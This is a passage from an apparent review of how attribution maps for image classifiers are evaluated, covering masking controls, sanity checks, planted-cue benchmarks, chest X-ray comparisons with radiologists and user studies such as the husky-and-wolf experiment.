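Networks trained only on the selected pixels did as well as networks trained on full images, even when a different architecture had selected the pixels. The paper concludes that the patterns are valid statistical signals in the data. Another possible explanation is that the arrangement of the pixels itself gives away the label, since the search selected pixels to support the label that the first network predicted. Rong and colleagues measured such a leak for other kinds of maps, but their figures don't establish how large any leak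 is here.

The patterns barely transferred without new training. A second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's sparse images correctly. Pixels that are sufficient for one network can therefore be nearly useless to another with the same architecture.

None of this makes a map unfaithful, since a faithful map has to show meaningless patterns if the classifier relies on them. The objection is also weaker for SMDL, LiMA and PhaseWin, which reveal patches or superpixels rather than scattered pixels, because a single superpixel can be large enough to show a bird's head or a piece of bark. But a superpixel of sky or table can still produce high confidence for the wrong reason.

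### The missing control: a third class

Finding a set of regions that gives high confidence in a misclassified photograph's true class is weak evidence about the cause of the error if a search can find such a set for almost any class. This is a concern because 49 regions can form 560 trillion sets. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug, which was classified as a newt when a few more pixels appeared, shows that a classifier can choose an unrelated class when it sees only part of a photograph. Yet a successful search is usually taken to mean that the image contained evidence for the true class and that other regions outweighed it.

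The obvious control is to run the same search, with the same regions and number of evaluations, for a third class that is neither the predicted nor the true one. "Washing machine" would be too easy a comparison for a photograph of a bird, since its probability starts near zero. The true class often ranks second or third, so a fairer choice is the class whose probability on the whole photograph is closest to that of the true class. However, some real evidence for the true species might also support a very similar one, so the control should include both related and unrelated classes.

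In the PhaseWin tests on ResNet-101, greedy search raised the true class's score to an average peak of 0.661 on misclassified photographs. If the search also raised matched classes that were neither the true nor the predicted one to 0.60, most of that result would reflect its ability to raise the score of other classes. A peak of only 0.05 for those classes would clearly show that the photographs contain evidence specific to the true class, though it wouldn't prove that the hidden regions caused the error.

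No published study seems to have run this control. The reported PhaseWin and LiMA tests do not include it, and *Overinterpretation* searched only for the predicted class. This is a serious gap in the evidence for explaining errors, but running the control would take little work because the existing programs already accept any class as the target.

The closest method is SEDC-T, from *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020). It removes segments of an image until the classifier predicts a chosen target class. At each step it looks for the largest difference between the scores of the target class and the predicted class. For misclassified images, the paper proposes using the true class as the target to find the parts that led to the error, so the search takes the score of the wrong class into account directly. Running SEDC-T with other target classes would show whether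 the true class is unusually easy to reach.

*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports a related test on photographs that each contain one of five kinds of object. The test applies masks made for each of the five classes and measures VGG-16's confidence in the object actually present. With the paper's own masks, confidence stayed high only under the mask for the correct class. With a competing method's masks, it stayed high under all five, so those masks were not class-specific. This test shows whether a mask for another class hides the real object, but not whether a search could produce high confidence in a class that is absent.

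### Why a very small region hardly changes the score

Because the insertion score weights each step by the share of the image it reveals, precision about a very small region counts for very little. Take an object of 16 by 16 pixels that covers 0.51% of the image and gives the target class a probability of 0.90, whatever else is visible. A perfect map reveals exactly those pixels first and scores

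0.90 × (1 − 0.0051/2) = 0.898

A coarse map reveals a block of 32 by 32 pixels around the object, which is four times too large, and scores

0.90 × (1 − 0.0204/2) = 0.891

The difference is 0.007, while the leading methods often differ by 0.1 or more. The deletion score has the same weakness, at 0.002 for the perfect map and 0.009 for the coarse one. These scores can show that a method finds the object early, but they barely show how precisely it marks the object. Imprecise marking was one of the two problems SMDL was meant to solve.

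On a misclassified image, the insertion score can give a method almost no credit for finding the decisive region. Suppose confidence in the true class rises to 0.80 when only the small object is visible, then falls to 0.05 when the next block of 32 by 32 pixels appears. The peak adds about 0.01 to the score. The highest confidence does record the 0.80, but it would be the same if the method had needed three quarters of the image to reach it. Counting only the highest confidence within the first 25% of the image helps, though a peak at half a percent still counts the same as one at 25%.

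### Conformal explainers

Directly measuring the size of a sufficient region avoids this weighting. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) turn an existing attribution map into a region that should preserve the prediction with a probability the user chooses. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses one group of examples to set a threshold so that a guarantee holds for new examples of the same kind.

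The method first takes k calibration images. For each image i, it finds the highest threshold σᵢ at which the pixels scoring σᵢ or more are enough, by themselves, to keep the classifier's label. It then chooses one threshold σ for all new images, the highest calibration value that satisfies

[(number of calibration images with σᵢ ≥ σ) + 1] / (k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate that the user accepts. With 99 calibration images and ε = 0.05, at least 94 of them must have a threshold of σ or higher, so σ is the sixth-lowest value. For a new image, the explanation consists of all pixels that score at least σ. (A new image's own threshold is then at least σ with a probability of 94%, not 95%, because of the added 1 in the formula. The gap shrinks as k grows.)

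Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods on six image collections with ResNet50. FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to estimate Shapley values quickly, generally gave the smallest regions, and Kernel SHAP gave much larger ones. Versions that kept whole superpixels did better than versions that kept single pixels, and preserved a share of predictions closer to the level the user had requested.

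The method always fills the excluded pixels with the same fixed values, usually zeros, so it guarantees only that the region preserves the prediction under that filling. The classifier might label the same region differently against a real background. The claim in the abstract is broader, that the region preserves the prediction "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features". The probabilistic definition of Wäldchen and colleagues, which draws the hidden inputs at random, comes closer to that claim.

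The theorem limits the chance that the explanation leaves out pixels from the image's own sufficient set, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is itself sufficient, which is what a user wants. The shared threshold is usually lower than the image's own, so the explanation usually contains extra pixels, and these can change the label, as they did with the ladybug.

The guarantee holds only on average, so it may offer little protection for wrong predictions. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of images and the explanations fail on 5% of all images, every failure could be on a misclassified image, and half the explanations of errors would then fail. The method also preserves the label the classifier gave, so for a misclassified image it finds support for the wrong class. It cannot do the same for the true class, because the classifier does not give the whole photograph that label.

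## Experiments in which the right regions are known

In masking experiments, researchers judge a map by how the classifier responds to altered images, so they have no independent record of the right answer. They can create one by building the images or the classifier so that the output has to depend on a particular region. They then check whether the map marks that region. The region usually contains an artificial cue, such as a pasted background or a tag in the corner, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Researchers can also use ordinary images and treat an expert's outline as the right answer, but this standard is weaker because the classifier may have used something outside the outline.

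### Randomising the network

The simplest test uses a known change to the network instead of a known region. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. In one version they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer was random. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy, but it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that stays the same after either change cannot depend on what the network learned about the classes.

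The experiments used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When the weights became random, the maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces contours without any classifier. A map can therefore show a sharp outline of a bird even when the network can no longer recognise birds.

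In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores had changed. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, unless Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores' absolute values. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which copies the photograph into the map. Someone who looks only at the strength of the colours could therefore mistake a randomized network's map for the trained network's.

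Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. SSIM (structural similarity) rates how alike two images look, from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, since maps of pure noise, generated separately for each network, would differ completely. Failing isn't conclusive either. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the object, and both maps may be right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the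 digit and another to classify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that decided the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the modified test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the randomisation test that starts at the output layer. The lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure, so they may still respond most strongly where the bird is. A faithful map of the partly randomised network would then still mark the bird. Randomisation is best used to reject a method whose maps never change, and it can't rank the methods that pass.

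### A planted background, wrong labels and unfamiliar images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave networks specific faults. For the first fault, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map. The strict version spreads all the importance evenly over the background. The lenient version weights the background according to the map that the same method produces for that background without the animal.

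| Method | SSIM with strict answer | SSIM with lenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal the background fault. The lenient scores only weakly support this, because they mostly show that a method's map of the background changes little when an animal covers part of it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did far better than a random order in the retraining test ROAR, almost completely miss the strict answer. They probably concentrate their scores on few pixels, while the strict answer spreads them evenly. The experiment also can't show whether a map would find a small cue, since the background fills most of each picture.

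For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They mapped the same training image with two networks, one that had learned it with the correct label and one that had learned it with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong label. The maps may still be faithful, since a network may use the same region for either label, as with the two similar barks in *BarkNet-Lite*.

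The third experiment fed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other data. A network trained only on digits will always mislabel a shoe. Its gradient maps of clothing still had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was 0.001. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.69 and −0.003. The maps looked alike because both showed the garment, although the two networks ranked its pixels in unrelated orders.

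In a study with 54 people, the participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
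| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. For the classifier that relied on the background, most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

### A tag that causes errors

A small planted cue is a harder test, and it can produce wrong predictions whose cause is known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they measured

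cue score = P(network predicts the cue's class after the cue is added)

on images that did not contain the cue and that the network had assigned to another class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

If the tag is associated with the class "pre-puberty", it will therefore usually cause a wrong prediction when pasted onto an X-ray of an older hand. The table compares maps of tagged images with a map that marks only the tag. In each cell, the first SSIM is for a network that relies on the tag and the second is for a normal network, which does not.

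| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods do mark a small visible cue, but the scores for networks that ignored the tag make that result much less useful. On the dog photographs, input gradients matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. A bright spot on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the tag influenced the output. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores both for networks that relied on the tag and for those that didn't, which fits its resemblance to an edge detector. Masking the tag and running the classifier again would be a more direct check.

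None of the methods reliably revealed the role of the blurred background. A map can mark the background but cannot show that the relevant property is its sharpness. A sepia tone presents the same problem because it does not correspond to any superpixel.

Adebayo and colleagues also imitated a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images, by comparing the maps of normal and tag-reliant networks on such images. For guided backpropagation, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.64 to 0.75, so its maps would hardly alert anyone. For the other three methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one of the networks, and no map of an untagged hand can point to a tag.

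To confirm a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise taking an image that contains the cue and making the map for the class associated with it. For an image of an older hand with a tag, that class is the wrong one. Their scores don't show whether a map for the true class would mark the tag as harmful, which is what SMDL and LiMA are designed to determine.

They also gave the maps to 200 people, some of whom they had warned about possible cues. For networks that relied on a cue, the median recommendation with SmoothGrad was 3 out of 5, with or without a warning, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The median fell below 3 only in the group that had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance. The warning and the visible map together were not enough to make people reject the faulty network.

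*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a similar planted cue to check its own faithfulness tests. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients scored higher than the original on both the planted-cue test and the faithfulness tests. This agreement gives some support to the faithfulness tests, though the experimenters had again chosen the cue.

### Grids in which only one cell can matter

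Planting a cue makes a network likely to use a region. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, instead made it impossible for the network to use certain regions. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and asked for a map of the class in the top left cell. The score is

L = positive attribution inside the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

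A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. In an ordinary network, however, the other three photographs can affect the output. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, the second dog may raise the score of the first breed, so a map that marks both could be right.

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers of VGG11 or ResNet18 and gave each cell its own final layer. In this arrangement, called DiFull, the other cells cannot affect the top left output. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell to detect methods that mark anything resembling the target. They made 2,000 maps per method.

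Grad-CAM made this error because it averages the derivatives. Suppose the derivative is 0.4 everywhere in the top left quarter and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.1. If a pattern has a strength of 2 in both photographs of the class, each gets 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. L is then 0.5 instead of 1, although one of the photographs had no influence. LayerCAM, a related method that does not average the derivatives, avoids the error.

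Gradient methods were nearly perfect in DiFull, since the derivative for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. In the ordinary connected grid, their pixel-level maps had almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside. Passing DiFull therefore shows that a method gives disconnected pixels little or no attribution, but not that it can identify the relevant cell when all the cells are connected.

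Occlusion, which slides a small mask across the image, also did well in DiFull because masking a disconnected cell changes nothing. RISE did poorly throughout, although about half of its DiFull maps were well placed. Its masks hide pixels in several cells at once, so an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with a relevant one. Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, and more would have reduced this noise.

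They also found that Grad-CAM's advantage in the connected grid came largely from explaining only the last part of the network. When Integrated Gradients started from the same layer, it located the correct cell about as well. Blurring its pixel-level map also helped, and with a smoothing window 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. But each cell is 224 pixels wide, so a blur that would spread a 16-pixel beak over much of the photograph can still improve the score. The grid doesn't measure how well a map marks a small region inside the correct cell. It also gives no evidence about errors, because Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence.

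### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests smaller regions, using computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can redraw any bird without one of its parts, and they trained the networks on incomplete birds as well as complete ones, so removing a wing doesn't make an image unfamiliar in the way a black patch does. The collection has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified the test images with 97.4% accuracy.

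Each species is a known combination of parts, so the sets of parts that suffice to identify it are also known. For example, the beak and tail may be enough to rule out the other 49 species. The first score below is the share of a sufficient set that the map marks, using whichever set fits the map best. The second score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the map's ranking of the parts and the drop in the class score when each part is removed. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation.

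For the third score, Hesse and colleagues chose two species other than the bird's own, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird. The map for each species should give more importance to the pair that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. Guessing would score 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| Method | Sufficient parts marked | Parts ranked correctly | Parts matched to other species |
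|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.78 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.61 / 0.75 |
| LIME | 0.89 / 0.94 / 0.95 | – | – |

(Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's maps as simply marking or not marking a region, so the last two scores don't apply to it.)

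Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because the methods localise poorly and the parts are small. Grad-CAM scored 0.94 on VGG16 but 0.80 on ResNet-50, which fits this explanation because VGG16's last layer has a finer grid. But grid size can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM did worst on the transformer, whose grid is also fairly fine.

The methods were better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them. The best ranking score in the table, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The weak ranking results are partly due to the standard used for comparison, which removes one part at a time and so ignores interactions between parts.

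The last column is the most relevant to wrong predictions. Integrated Gradients did well on all three networks, while Grad-CAM on the transformer did no better than guessing. But the networks classified 98 to 100% of the birds correctly, so each made at most about ten errors on the 500 test images, and Hesse and colleagues excluded misclassified birds from the first score. A network that mistakes one species for another may not have used a sufficient set of parts.

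BagNet, a network that examines small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score, 0.90. Its structure resembles an attribution map, so the map simplifies it less. Even the best method for explaining an existing network may give less accurate explanations than a network designed to be explained.

### Newer benchmarks and the gap for subset search

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background gives no clue to the label, so the network has to find the shape. Some shapes are very small, so the dataset directly tests how well Grad-CAM's coarse maps can locate them. Even here, the known region is only an upper limit on what the network uses, because it could recognise a triangle from one corner. A map that marked only that corner would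 be faithful but would miss most of the known region.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 use outlines of objects in photographs instead of planted evidence, but neither design can show whether a map correctly explains an error. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It always explains the predicted class, so for a misclassified photograph it compares a map for the wrong class with the outline of an object from another class. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tests 15 methods on two networks and excludes misclassified photographs.

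SMDL, LiMA and PhaseWin seem never to have been tested in a published planted-evidence experiment like those above. The closest test is in *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which uses LiMA during training to steer classifiers towards the object and then checks whether the maps fall on it. The maps matched the object outlines better after this training, including RISE and Grad-CAM maps, which had played no part in it. According to the paper, such agreement "alone still does not prove causal reliance".

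The tagged X-rays would make a suitable test. Suppose a network gives the true age group of a tagged hand a probability of 0.05 on the whole image, 0.90 with the tag masked, and 0 when only the tag is visible. With PhaseWin's two-sided value,

F(tag) = 0 + 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85

so a search for the true class should put the tag at or near the end of the order. A search for the wrong class should put it at or near the beginning. Running both searches on tag-reliant and normal networks would also reveal false alarms. For an error with a single known cause, this would test the claim that the regions left dark include the one responsible.

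### Outlines of objects

The pointing game, a common test with object outlines, counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring point lies on the object. On correctly detected objects in COCO scenes, Gu and colleagues report hit rates of 0.175 for Grad-CAM, 0.950 for RISE and 0.989 for greedy search with 100 regions. RISE comes close to greedy search here but is well behind on insertion, at 0.441 against 0.546, because the pointing game checks only the highest-scoring point, while insertion also depends on the order of the other regions.

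Outlines of the right regions matter most in medicine, where a map may persuade a doctor that a classifier used the right part of the image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset, and combined 30 networks into an ensemble for each test. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others did so independently to show how closely radiologists agree.

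Saporta and colleagues used two measures in the comparison, overlap and hit rate. They turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. Overlap is the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate comes from the pointing game, for which the radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding.

Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 was generally the best combination. Its overlap, averaged over the ten findings, was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

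Maps could be poor even for findings that the network recognised well. For support devices such as tubes and wires, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well the network separates images with and without a finding, was 0.969 out of 1. But the map's peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the network or the map is at fault. The network might recognise a device from a part that the radiologists did not outline, or the map might not highlight the part that the network used.

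### Small findings and low confidence

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred several times in one image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the journal version of the study, mentions only size and shape in its summary.

Some of the size effect comes from the overlap measure itself, because the same error lowers the overlap far more for a small finding than for a large one. Suppose a map marks a square that is 8 pixels too wide on every side. For a finding of 16 by 16 pixels, the overlap is 256/1,024 = 0.25. For one of 112 by 112 pixels, it is 12,544/16,384 = 0.77. The measure can't explain the whole effect, though, because the radiologists faced the same small findings and the gap for lung lesions was also large when measured by hits.

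The study also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. This suggests that maps for a missed true class will be less dependable, because the network responds weakly to that class. But the main comparison covered only present findings that the network had detected, so that classification errors would not count against the maps. It therefore did not directly test maps of wrong predictions.

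In a later study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) provide some evidence on missed findings. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested both models there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings with a radiologist benchmark, the hit rate was 0.575 for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 and 0.381 on the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

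The hit rate varied greatly with the finding. For DenseNet-121 it was 0.964 for enlarged hearts in images from the NIH and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in images from Hanoi. An enlarged heart is fairly easy to hit because it is large and in a predictable place.

At Stanford, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.541 for all outlined findings and 0.687 for those it detected, so the rate for those it missed must have been below 0.541. Its maps for the true class were therefore less accurate on these errors, as the effect of confidence would suggest. The transformer showed the reverse. Its hit rate was 0.368 for all findings and 0.151 for those it detected, so the pattern doesn't hold for every network.

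### Can the location of the map reveal an error?

Outlines fail completely for one kind of wrong prediction. If a network reports a lesion that isn't there, the radiologist has nothing to outline. Chapagai and colleagues got around this by asking only whether the map was concentrated on the chest. For each prediction they computed

E = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

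A map spread evenly over the image gives E = 1. The next test was whether E was higher for correct reports of a finding than for false ones. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false, depending on the network and site.

For DenseNet-121, the table shows the chance that a correct report has a higher value than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold.

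| Site | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted false reports better than map concentration did at every site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reports were false. Keeping the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by map concentration raised the share of false reports from 63.6% to 64.8%.

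Combining the map with confidence didn't help either. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a combination at the NIH and could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for both networks at every site. In Hanoi, adding the map lowered DenseNet-121's result by 0.023. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH after accounting for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi.

Part of the reason is that DenseNet-121 averages each feature map before its final layer, so the class score is a constant plus the average of the Grad-CAM values, taken before negative values are set to zero. The map shows how that score, which the user already has, is distributed over the image. It can add information about location, but it gives no independent evidence of whether the prediction is right.

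DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest when the networks missed a finding than when they correctly predicted its absence. This fits the idea that a misclassified image can contain real but insufficient evidence for the true class. However, most of these near misses could already be identified from their confidence scores, which were just below the threshold.

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer with random weights, the average correlation with the original maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they couldn't be used to separate correct reports from false ones. They may still be faithful, because if a network classifies a harmless shadow in the lung as a lesion, its map should highlight an area inside the chest.

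A map can be more informative when it highlights something specific. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) shows an X-ray in which a classifier wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, and all four maps compared highlighted a tube. A radiologist would have had no pneumothorax to outline, but the maps suggested a plausible cause of the false diagnosis. Digitally removing the tube and running the classifier again would test whether it caused the error.

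## Experiments with people who are shown the maps

The map of the chest tube is useful only if it makes a radiologist doubt the diagnosis. A map might help someone notice that a prediction is wrong, or understand an error they already know about. Researchers have tested both uses with volunteers, students and doctors, mostly using Grad-CAM and other standard methods.

### The husky in the snow

The best-known evidence that maps help comes from the LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

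The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the predictions but no maps. Eight predictions were correct. The errors were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with LIME's maps and asked again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background.

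| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. A single visible cue accounted for every prediction, including both errors, and nearly half the students had suspected it before they saw a map. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so the second look may explain part of the change.

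### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky experiment with separate groups and a stricter measure. They asked people to predict the classifier's output rather than say whether they trusted it, reasoning that someone who understands a classifier can predict its output.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its output for seven new ones without a map. While studying, six groups saw maps from attribution methods, one group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each photograph, made without using the classifier. About 240 people took part in each of three experiments. The score below is a group's accuracy over all three rounds divided by that of the group without maps.

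| Maps | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last round supported the husky result. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. The control maps gave no such benefit, so the improvement didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

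To study errors in the fox experiment, Colin and colleagues chose the kit fox and the red fox because ResNet50 often confuses them, and they showed participants equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. None of the methods helped. The group without maps was right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so fifteen examples may have been too few for anyone to learn such a fine distinction.

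Colin and colleagues favour another explanation, that a map shows where the evidence is but not what the classifier found there. If it marks the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, colour or size mattered. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful the more similar these regions were. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method. The maps of the tree-bark classifier had the same problem.

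### The same map for two answers

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already raised this objection in a broader argument for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin's example is a photograph of a dog with two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would find it reasonable, but the flute map would have looked just as reasonable if the classifier had labeled the dog a flute.

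Demonstrations of a method commonly showed maps for the correct class only, which Rudin considers misleading. Viewers gain confidence in both the method and the classifier, although the maps might look the same if the classifier were always wrong.

One photograph can't show how often this happens, and there are counterexamples, such as the RISE maps for "sheep" and "cow", which marked different animals. Two nearly identical maps can also both be faithful. Still, the argument is a reason not to judge a prediction by one map alone. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, a project on spinal X-rays, addresses this by giving clinicians two maps, the most persuasive one for a fracture and the most persuasive one against it. This approach assumes that people can weigh the two maps against each other.

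### Picking the right map out of four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested that ability in 19 online studies with 50 people each. Two of the methods they studied, Grad-CAM and BagNet (the network that adds up evidence from small patches), produce heat maps. In the simpler task, people saw one photograph and one map, without the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was right.

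| Maps and photographs | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The figures do show that the maps barely helped people separate right predictions from wrong ones. They don't show that the maps increased belief, because no group judged the predictions without maps. (With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to go on.)

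The harder task was closer to how someone might investigate an error. People saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and picked the one for the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They were better at identifying the map for the class the classifier had predicted, succeeding 53.6% of the time on the misclassified birds.

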